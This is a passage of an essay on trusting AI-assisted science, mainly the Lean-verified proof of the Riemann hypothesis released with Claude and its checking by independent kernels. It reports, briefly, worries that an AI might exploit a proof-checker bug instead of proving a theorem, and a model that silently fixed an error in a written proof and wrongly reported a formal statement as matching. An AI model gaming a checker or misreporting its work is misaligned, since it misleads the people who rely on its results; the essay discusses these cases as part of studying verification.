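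Black hole imaging illustrates how transparency can help physicists anticipate errors. Several of the 2019 methods penalised abrupt changes in brightness. Theory predicts that a sufficiently sharp image of a black hole would show brightness dropping abruptly at the inner edge of the ring. Physicists who know about the penalty can therefore predict, before running any test, that it might blur this edge. If a neural network had learned from its training pictures to smooth out abrupt changes, physicists might discover this only after drawing a wrong conclusion from its images.

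Reliabilists reply that nobody can check every step of a large computation, so demanding complete transparency would rule out much of modern science. This is true, but Creel does not ask to check every step. Reliabilists also argue that knowing how a program reached its output does not show that the output is true. Durán points out that Wu and Zhang could have traced exactly which facial features their network used and still have had no reason to believe its output. He grants, though, that an explanation might reveal that a network does not use information scientists consider relevant. That would be a reason to reject its results, even though a good explanation is not enough reason to accept them.

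Explanations can be wrong too. Doboszewski and Elder cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who warns that a simple model built afterwards to imitate a network shows only one way the network might work. She prefers models that people can understand from the start. These take more expert effort to build, and Doboszewski and Elder see little need for them in astronomy as long as other methods can check the results.

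Ratti combines both concerns in the idea of epistemic control, which he adapts from debates about who is responsible for autonomous weapons. A method has to meet its field's standards and also be traceable, and neural networks can make traceability difficult. In psychiatry, for example, researchers used to choose the features a program would look for in brain scans, such as the thickness of the cortex. If a network constructs its own features, a psychiatrist may not be able to say what they are.

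Ratti replies to Humphreys's pessimism by arguing that Humphreys concentrated on how networks represent data and overlooked other parts of the work that scientists still control. The EHT survey supports this, since people chose the invented sources, set the standard for passing and decided which features of the image to believe. They could still make all of those choices if a neural network did the reconstruction. But Ratti also notes that control does not guarantee success. People fully controlled the simulations of Sagittarius A*, in the sense that they wrote every equation, and the simulations still do not fit.

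### Whether discoveries need human understanding

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, argue that AI has moved through the history of physics in reverse. Early programs searched for equations, as Kepler did. Many of the most prominent recent programs predict protein shapes or the weather without producing an explicit law. They compare this to the way Mayan astronomers forecast eclipses without a theory of gravity.

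Shalyt and colleagues take seriously the possibility that human understanding does not matter. AI systems might develop mathematics that they could share with each other but not explain to people, and insisting on human understanding might then only slow progress. People would then need another way to recognise an important discovery, and Shalyt and colleagues suggest measuring how far the new representation compresses what it describes. This would be a useful sign, but it could not replace a test against observations, because a compact description of faulty simulations would also score well.

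In the end they side with understanding, partly because models that predict without explaining are harder to supervise and harder to prove wrong. They also argue that a crisis can force scientists to replace a theory's principles, whereas people can only retrain a black box. A reliabilist can accept this, since reliabilism concerns when to believe a result and not how to find the next one. Finding the next one takes more than justified belief. For example, astronomers have good reason to believe that the ring in the image of Sagittarius A* is real, but that does not tell them which assumption in their simulations to change.

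## Computer-checked proofs, from the four-colour theorem to the Riemann hypothesis

Since 1976, when Appel and Haken announced their proof of the four-colour theorem, mathematicians have had to decide whether to trust calculations that nobody can follow. Appel and Haken left 1,834 cases to a computer, each an arrangement of countries. The smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of these arrangements, but the computer showed that if a map containing any of them needed five colours, a smaller map would too. There can therefore be no smallest map that needs five colours, which means that no map needs five.

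In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could survey the proof of the four-colour theorem, meaning read it through and check each step. He argued that it had a gap, "filled by the results of a well-thought-out experiment", and that anyone who accepted it was changing the meaning of "proof". The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. He saw no more reason to reject a proof because professionals find it hard than because students do.

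The philosopher Ulianov Montano thinks mathematicians disliked the proof because it was ugly, not because they doubted it. Later events fit his view fairly well. Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics* records that Georges Gonthier verified the four-colour theorem in 2004 with the proof assistant Coq, and that this and similar achievements drew "very little reaction" from mathematicians. If doubt had been the main problem, such a thorough check should have relieved them. But by then they had also had nearly thirty years to get used to the theorem.

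Human checking was not enough for some proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson used long computer calculations to prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls. A panel of referees spent years on the proof and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, to check the whole proof with proof assistants.

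### How a proof assistant works

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts a proof as formal only if every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that people generally leave the checking to a computer.

Even 2 + 2 = 4 needs a proof at this level. Lean, the proof assistant in the Riemann case, builds the natural numbers from 0 and an operation that gives the next number, so 2 is next(next(0)). Two rules define addition:

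a + 0 = a

a + next(b) = next(a + b)

Applying the second rule twice and the first rule once gives

2 + next(next(0)) = next(2 + next(0)) = next(next(2 + 0)) = next(next(2)),

which is 4. A program can check each of these steps by comparing symbols, without any idea of what a number is. Proofs of hard theorems use more rules and far more steps, but the checking is of the same kind.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. A person or an AI writing a proof can use shortcuts, such as a command that searches for a way to finish a step. Lean expands the shortcut into basic steps and passes them to the kernel. A faulty shortcut does no harm, because the kernel rejects any invalid steps it produces.

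Readers therefore have to trust the kernel rather than the argument, and they have to know that the formal statement means what they think it means.

In 2026, it became harder to take the kernel's reliability for granted. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents had become very effective at finding flaws in Lean's software, including the kernel. Some people worried that an AI asked for a difficult proof might instead look for a bug to exploit. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, calls this worry theoretical because he had not seen an agent try it without being told to. But people did find bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers.

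Checking the same proof with several kernels written by different people helps protect against programming mistakes, because the kernels are unlikely to share one. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, went further by supervising Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as it wrote a kernel called con-leche and a proof that the kernel is consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be read as a true statement about sets. The kernel therefore cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory, on which most of mathematics rests, already contains one. Nobody can entirely remove the assumption that set theory is consistent, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

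This is somewhat circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A serious enough bug in that kernel could have made it accept a false consistency proof. But a false theorem would then still have to pass con-leche itself and the kernels that other people wrote. Breitner also had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A mistake in the software that runs one of these two checkers is unlikely to affect the other.

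### The Riemann hypothesis and the release of its proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

At s = 2, for example, the sum is about 1.645. Here s can be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum settles on a value only if the real part is greater than 1, but ζ can be extended to every other complex number except 1 in exactly one way that is smooth in a strict sense. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part ½.

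These zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis holds, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than √x·ln(x)/(8π) for every x ≥ 2,657. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to one trillion, so the error would be at most about 1.1 million, or 0.003%.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude, consisting of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), the files contain around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no explanatory comments. Reading them at five seconds a line, eight hours a day, every day, would take about eight years.

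Alpöge published a four-page note with the code but no readable paper. He wrote that a prose version existed and gave an enormous page count for it, which many outlets repeated. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called the number a joke and that the prose version is about 60,000 pages long.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes repeated attempts in which Alpöge's expertise played a major part, though he says Claude got ahead of him near the end. The work took about six weeks. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method depends on polynomials that reach zero many times over at the same point. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these polynomials, and Alpöge credits Claude with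 the decisive idea for imitating one.

### The route of the proof

Mathematicians could describe the outline of the argument within a day. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the code, illustrates it with a sum over primes:

G(y) = (sum over n ≤ y of Λ(n)·(y/n − 1)) − y·ln(y) + (1 + γ)·y

Here Λ(n) is ln(p) if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The last two terms remove the general trend and leave the fluctuations. Each zero of ζ adds a wave to those fluctuations, and a zero with real part β adds one whose height grows like y^β. If every nontrivial zero has real part ½, then

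(G(y) − ln(2π)) / √y

stays between about −0.046 and 0.046. At y = 10 it is about 0.007.

A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows like y^0.6 and would eventually exceed this band. The proof rules out such zeros by showing that certain combinations of prime sums never rise much faster than √y over long ranges, from some large Y up to Y^1.5. This upper bound is enough without a matching lower bound, because a growing wave that dips below the trend must also rise above it. So no zero can have a real part greater than ½. A symmetry of ζ pairs each nontrivial zero s with another at 1 − s, so no nontrivial zero can have a real part less than ½ either.

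Proving the ceiling is the hard part. It takes long chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, and tools from several other branches of number theory. The chain has about √x links for prime sums up to x, so it would have about a million for x equal to one trillion. The steps from the ceiling to the hypothesis are much more familiar, and Lean has also checked them separately, with the ceiling as an explicit assumption. Mathematicians therefore know that the proof of the ceiling is the part that needs a new explanation.

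### Four questions, answered within a day

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions for judging AI-written Lean code in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors? Does it prove the statement it appears to prove? Does the proof hold without exploiting a bug in the kernel? The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four on 21 November.

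The statement took little new work because Alpöge's main theorem uses a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that definition, so he could not word it to suit his proof. By contrast, Axiom Math's Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state the result, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

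Large proofs can be difficult to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann code, and all got the same exported file. This file is a plain record of the proof with no runnable code, so checkers could read it without risk from malicious instructions in the original code.

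Code that compiles can also prove something other than what it appears to prove, for instance because its author has redefined a term. Volunteers guarded against this by writing a separate file that contained only the statement of the theorem and drew only on Mathlib. Two independent programs, Comparator and a function of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in that file.

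That left the possibility of a kernel bug, which the volunteers addressed by running several kernels. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the results at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the day of the release:

| Time (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Recheck every file with Lean's own kernel | All accepted |
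| 19:05 | Check the export with nanoda, an independent kernel | Accepted after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | Check the export with con-leche | Accepted after about 3 minutes |
| 21:19 | Compare the five main theorems with the reference statements | All five match |
| About 21:55 | Check every file with lean4lean, another independent kernel | All accepted |

Five of the files passed lean4lean only after Andrew Sutherland raised its step limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time did not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition it uses. A newer version of con-leche supported it. Neither problem indicated an error in the proof, and no checker rejected any of its steps.

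The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier writes that this check, one of the slowest, had not finished on the morning of 22 November. The same kernel had already accepted all 175,187 files one by one, which made the unfinished run less important.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, repeated the work on other computers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by 21 November all 175,187 files had compiled and Lean's kernel had accepted every one. Nanoda had also checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the five main theorems depend, and found no errors. The main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Any extra assumption in the code, such as the hypothesis itself,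 would have been listed among the axioms.

Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks without Claude, since the files are public and other people wrote nanoda and lean4lean. This matters because Claude wrote the proof and con-leche, and helped Sutherland and Rubinstein run their checks. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and he released the proof the day after that company's stock-market debut. Sutherland put the chance that anything was "fishy" at approximately zero.

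In his 1979 article, Tymoczko imagined a supercomputer that reported a proof too long and complex for any mathematician to understand except in the most general terms. He asked whether anyone could have enough faith in computers to accept it. The Lean and Mathlib communities took a day to declare "full confidence" in such a proof. They had to trust only that several simple programs had not all made the same mistake about the rules of logic, not that Claude is usually right about number theory. Astronomers had to take much more on trust when they chose imaging methods for a black hole.

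A proof that people can read is not necessarily easier to trust. On the day of the release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo, working without AI, set out a proof of a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that within about eight hours several people using AI models had reported problems with the draft. The number theorist Brian Conrad had already been reading it for months.

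### What only people can check

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but only a person can confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intend. Buzzard gives the example of a statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, because a false statement can be well formed.

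Nobody could prove that version, though, so trying to prove it would have exposed the mistake. Once a theorem has a proof, the errors to worry about are those that make the theorem too easy to prove.

Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis is short enough to examine for both kinds of error. It gives a complex number s the real part ½ whenever s meets three conditions:

- ζ is zero at s
- s is not a negative even number
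- s is not 1

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what happens when someone removes the clause about negative even numbers from a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The statement then applies to s = −2 and is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. The clause excludes the trivial zeros, and a reader can see that it excludes nothing else.

Removing the condition that s is not 1 has no effect. Mathematically, ζ has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's ζ has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. This is not zero, so the statement doesn't apply to s = 1 even without the condition. David Loeffler, who built Mathlib's ζ with Michael Stoll, left the condition out of his first version of the statement until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would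 have been false.

Someone could make the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis too easy to prove by adding a condition, for example that the real part of s is greater than 1. The result would be true, and every kernel would accept a proof of it, but it would be worthless because mathematicians have known for centuries that ζ has no zeros there.

Alpöge's release also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Mathlib had no ready-made version of these statements, so the release contains its own, and they deserve a closer look. One of them says that every zero with a real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½. Suppose it said "at least 0" instead. One of the simplest L-functions uses only odd numbers:

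1 + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + … = (1 − 1/2^s)·ζ(s)

The factor 1 − 1/2^s is zero when s is any integer multiple of about 9.06i, including 0, where i is the square root of −1. All these points have real part 0, so each would be a counterexample if the inequality were not strict. The strict inequality excludes them, as it does in the usual version of the hypothesis.

A reader also has to know that Mathlib's ζ is the Riemann zeta function. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … wherever that sum converges, and that it is complex-differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a reader who checks those two theorems doesn't need to follow how Loeffler and Stoll constructed it.

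Anyone who still distrusts the definition can avoid it altogether. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number n above 5,040,

(sum of the divisors of n) < e^γ · n · ln(ln(n)).

Guy Robin proved in 1984 that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The divisors of 5,040 add up to 19,344, slightly above the limit of about 19,237, so 5,040 is an exception. For 10,080 the sum is 39,312, below the limit of about 39,878. The inequality involves neither complex numbers nor ζ, so it is much easier to check that its formal version is right. The formal version also passed a full Comparator run.

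### Shortening the proof and explaining it

Maier wrote on 22 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage called the news amazing but repeated his usual message to students, that the goal is to understand, not to be first. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were. Torres reports that Tao put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean.

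Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist at Jean Monnet University in France, called the proof "gorgeous" in an online chat because, he said, it contained practically all the number theory of the past 50 years. Nobody could have followed the proof at that point, so he was admiring the mathematics it used. Stuart defines the aesthetic value of an experiment as the pleasure of experiencing it first-hand. If the same definition applies to proofs, nobody could yet say how much aesthetic value this one had.

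Alpöge had expected others to simplify the argument quickly. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, published a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that it passed all its checks, including those by six kernels, in a five-hour run the next day.

At five seconds a line, someone could read the 76,000 lines in about 13 days instead of eight years. But the edition Sernau released to be more readable has 300,000 lines. A shorter proof is easier to store and check, but a reader may need the names and intermediate steps it leaves out. Shortening a proof also doesn't require anyone to understand it, because a program can try deleting or merging steps and keep each change that leaves a proof the kernel accepts. The LIGO team's clean-up program worked in a similar way,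 removing mirrors that barely affected the sensitivity.

The readable account that has gone furthest is Rubinstein's. He began a guide to the proof for ζ alone, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The first version, on 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. It works in the style of classical number theory and explains the argument in this order:

thirteen hypotheses → main inequality → Riemann hypothesis

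The main inequality is an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from this inequality and two other estimates that it proves from published results. It then reduces the main inequality to the thirteen hypotheses. It states all thirteen in classical terms and identifies which inputs come from the Lean code, but it does not prove any of the hypotheses outright. It also works through the simplest case of the construction in full.

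The gap in the guide does not affect the theorem, which has its own complete proof in Lean. But someone who masters all 265 pages will understand why the Riemann hypothesis follows from thirteen other statements without yet knowing why those statements are true. The guide is still an improvement on 17 million lines of code, because number theorists can now work on the thirteen statements separately and may recognise some of them.

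The guide also needs checking, because the kernels did not check it. Torres describes an October 2026 warning from Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues, who showed that the Lean proof of another AI result, on the equations of fluid flow, did not correspond to the written proof published with it. Lean could have verified a correct argument while the written one contained a mistake. The same could happen with any prose account of the Riemann proof. One remedy is to write each of the thirteen hypotheses in Lean, then check that they follow from Alpöge's code and that the main inequality follows from them. The online guide to the code contains a similar check for the last part of the argument, from the ceiling on prime sums to the Riemann hypothesis.

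Opinions differ on how long a full explanation will take. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres also quotes, expects that distilling the ideas will take years. Sernau removed more than 99% of the code in five days, but that is weak evidence about how long an explanation will take, because an explanation has to suit human readers and a kernel can't check whether it does.

A good test of an explanation would be whether people could use it to extend the proof. Alpöge's five theorems cover ζ and Dirichlet L-functions, but mathematicians expect the same pattern of zeros in much broader families. Someone who understood why the ceiling on prime sums holds should be able to predict which of those families the method can reach and where it would fail. A person would have to make this prediction before anyone ran the code, because an AI might extend the proof without any person understanding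 it.

Number theorists have started explaining the proof to each other in person. Jack Thorne gave a talk about it at the University of Cambridge on 1 December, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre.

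## Hundreds of AI-written theorems and the question of what they are worth

A lecture on one proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, filled a lecture theatre. About six weeks before Alpöge released that proof, OpenAI had published papers on 372 open problems in a single day, too many for each to have its own lecture.

An unreleased OpenAI model produced the 722 papers. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

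OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions amount to 6% of the problems attempted. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each full solution took about 17 attempts' worth of computing. OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders have little evidence for estimating how often the model produces a convincing but false proof.

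Lean removes that worry for part of the release. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts, about 42%. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three papers because of a sign error and revised more than a dozen others. The three withdrawn papers, none of which had Lean code, are under 1% of the roughly 420 without a formalised main result, but nobody knows how many of those 420 an expert had read closely.

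The 42% figure is also somewhat high. Buzzard reported on Xena in November that 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers sets out a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. Buzzard adds that OpenAI had never said otherwise. That leaves about 250 theorems whose correctness was easy to check, provided someone confirms that each formal statement matches the paper's. As of mid-November, no one had yet done this systematically.

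### Sorting the results

No proof assistant can rank theorems by importance. Leech and colleagues note that the release covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, but AI systems had compiled that list. Leech and colleagues rated individual results themselves for significance, originality, practical use and whether other work could build on them.

One of the results they singled out would settle a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. This version asks whether an algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. The new 62-page proof would extend this to fractions. The result's importance was obvious long before anyone could say how far to trust the proof, which depends on two other papers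 in the release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the whole argument would have about an 86% chance of being right.

Many specialists reacted within two days. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human who did this would receive "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called the solutions to two very different problems "deeply creative" and recognised a technique of his own in them. The technique replaces a smooth space called a manifold with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer's judgement is more informative than general astonishment because he knew the technique and could see how far the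 model had taken it from its usual setting. Few people could have judged those two solutions this way, and because the release covers most of mathematics, each result needs its own small group of specialists.

### One theorem's first seven weeks

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis, drew the most attention. Before October, nobody had proved that any strip of fixed width between real parts 0 and 1 was free of nontrivial zeros of the zeta function. OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and by symmetry no nontrivial zero has a real part below 1/8. It proves the same upper limit for the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions.

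The number of primes up to x therefore differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly x^(7/8). At x = one trillion, this bound is about 32 billion, nearly as large as the number of primes itself (37.6 billion), so it is almost useless. At x = 10⁸⁰, the bound is about 10⁷⁰ and there are more than 10⁷⁷ primes, so the error is at most roughly two parts in 100 million.

The result was quick to check but took more thought to judge. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own zeta function, and by 10 October someone outside OpenAI had repeated the check. The paper itself describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts that he had considered such a theorem "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues called its significance unprecedented but quoted a first reaction that there was "nothing much"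 original in it. They also quoted the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called it a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also getting the full hypothesis.

Mathematicians could use the theorem immediately. Four other papers in the release cite it, and Leech and colleagues point to later work that builds on it. Then, on 20 November, Alpöge proved the full hypothesis, which is a stronger result. The earlier theorem was still true, but its value now lay almost entirely in its method. A number theorist looking for ideas may still learn more from its 199 pages of ordinary mathematics than from the 17 million lines of Lean in Alpöge's proof.

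### When the paper and the formal proof disagree

Readers who learn from a written paper need it to be correct, and a formal proof of the same theorem does not guarantee that it is. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) looked for differences between written proofs and their formal versions. They gave an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, two short written proofs to translate into Lean. They also took OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which predates the October release, and compared two of its estimates with the corresponding Lean code.

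| What the argument proves | In the text | In Lean |
|---|---|---|
| x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 | Factorises it, wrongly, as (x − 1)(x + 1)² | Uses the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1) |
| For a symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of its square never add up to less than zero | Changes coordinates to simplify the matrix | Adds the squares of the original entries |
| A bound used in the fluid-flow proof | Assumes control of four extra derivatives | Assumes control of five |
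| A bound on the effect of pressure | Depends on the size of a velocity difference | Depends also on how fast that difference varies in space |

The first row is the most worrying. At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but the factorisation in the text gives −1. The model repaired the error without flagging it, and Lean accepted the repaired proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof could have concluded that the written argument was sound.

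The third row is less alarming. Both versions bound a function by adding up contributions from different frequencies in two dimensions. With four extra derivatives, the contribution of a frequency at distance r from zero shrinks like 1/r³. The number of frequencies at that distance grows like r, so their total contribution shrinks like 1/r². The sum over all distances is then finite, so the paper's estimate looks right. Lean's weaker version is enough for the formal proof, but a mathematician who wants to use the stronger estimate elsewhere has only the written argument.

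Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the theorem is true, and they do not say that OpenAI's written proof has an error or how often such mismatches occur. Two toy problems and two estimates from one long proof show that mismatches happen, including in important work, but not that they are common.

They also prove that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no whole-number solutions, and then says something trivial about n. If no such number exists, n is undefined, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the passage. Lean's usual way of writing "the smallest number" gives 0 in that case, so the code compiles anyway. To refuse in exactly the right cases, a translator would have to solve a problem that no algorithm can solve. This limit concerns the hardest cases.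 It does not explain why a model changed a factorisation of a cubic or mean that translators will often fail on ordinary papers.

Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so it does not check for differences between them. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, using Euclid's *Elements*. A faithful version of one of Euclid's proofs by contradiction has to construct the same extra point and apply each earlier proposition where Euclid applies it. This standard exposed flaws in Euclid's text and in translations of it that a looser formal proof would not have revealed, including a step that cites the wrong proposition.

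Many differences between a formal proof and the published mathematics are harmless. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used two AI agents, one to compare parts of Anthropic's formal proof with the published papers and another to challenge the first agent's findings. Some intermediate results in the formal proof covered only the special curves it needed, and others used different definitions from the papers. None of the differences Asher investigated turned out to be a mathematical error.

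A mismatch in the theorem's statement is more serious than one in its proof. In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare 201 main results from the October release with their informal descriptions. One paper states that a two-dimensional object with certain properties exists, but the formal version allows any dimension, which makes it easier to prove. A reviewer needs to look at only 24 of the 4,550 definitions and theorems that the main theorem's file draws on to see the omission. GPT-6 Astra had access to the whole project and still reported a match, although OpenAI's notes mention the missing condition. Shen and colleagues have not yet had people confirm their model's other findings, so there is no reliable error rate for the release.

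Meta's experience suggests that the error rate can be very high when AI does both the translating and the checking. In spring 2026 the company announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It reported formalising 56% of the intended statements in one of these books. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined that book and could not find one accurate statement among those formalised.

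### Whether a proof has to be understood

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede hold that other mathematicians must be able to follow a proof and pass it on. De Toffoli has argued elsewhere that even careful mathematicians make mistakes, and that sharing arguments lets the community find them. Duede gave another reason in earlier work with Davey, where they denied that a long record of success could turn an unexplained claim into mathematical knowledge.

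Proof assistants weaken the first reason, because a kernel finds faulty steps more reliably than referees do. They also answer much of the second, because people understand how the kernel works and do not have to rely on the AI's record. But they cannot make a reader understand why the theorem holds. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, says he believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", and he does not think he knows them until he has studied them. By that standard, mathematicians do not know most of the theorems they cite, which they also accept from others, though outsiders can at least test Lean.

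In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) points out that mathematicians have long worked with two ideas of proof. David Hilbert defined the first about a century ago as a list of formal statements, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier ones. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has tried to publish proofs that strictly follow Hilbert's rules. The second is an argument that mathematicians wrote for each other, assuming that someone could formalise it if necessary. AI can now produce the formal version without the argument that used to come first.

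Defenders of such proofs can reply that a certified truth is useful immediately and that someone can explain it later. Other papers used the quasi-Riemann hypothesis within days, which supports the first claim. Number theorists had also proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or something like it, and those theorems now hold without the assumption, whether or not anyone understands why. Bastounis and colleagues, who are critical of AI translation, agree that bare true-or-false answers can be useful.

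Certified theorems need some upkeep to stay usable, though. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes moving several collections of formal proofs to a common version of Lean and its library. In a project written by people, 222 of 4,898 theorems (4.5%) stopped working, compared with 67% in a collection of solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. The old proofs remain valid in the versions they were written for, but they need repairs before anyone can build on them in the new one.

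A promise to explain results later is harder to keep when there are hundreds of theorems. If two referees each spent 20 hours on every one of the 722 papers, the reviews would take almost 29,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. The model, at three hours a result, needed about 1,100 hours for all 372. Readers will probably explain the most famous theorems first, and some of the others may never be explained.

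### Tao and Bessis on what mathematicians reward

Terence Tao had predicted this backlog in a public lecture in July. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), the essay based on that lecture, begins with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and shows why it is not enough. People would produce many wrong solutions, so someone has to verify the solutions. A verified proof may be unreadable, so someone has to write it up clearly. Other mathematicians then have to absorb it and use it in their own work. Finally, the result has to enter textbooks in its most natural form, with the best proof rather than the first one. Tao considers this last stage the slowest and the most valuable.

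Mathematicians could once reward the first stage and get most of the others with it, because someone who solved a hard problem had usually developed a technique and could teach it to students and explain it to colleagues. AI can produce the solution without the other stages. Tao compares this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. He therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and organising what others have proved.

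Better writing by AI would solve only part of the problem. Tao warns that a text can be too polished. People writing up a proof tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. A proof that presents the routine and difficult steps equally smoothly can be easy to read but hard to learn from. Tao recalls that the mathematician Jean Bourgain's papers frustrated him when he was young, but that he learned how Bourgain thought by working through them.

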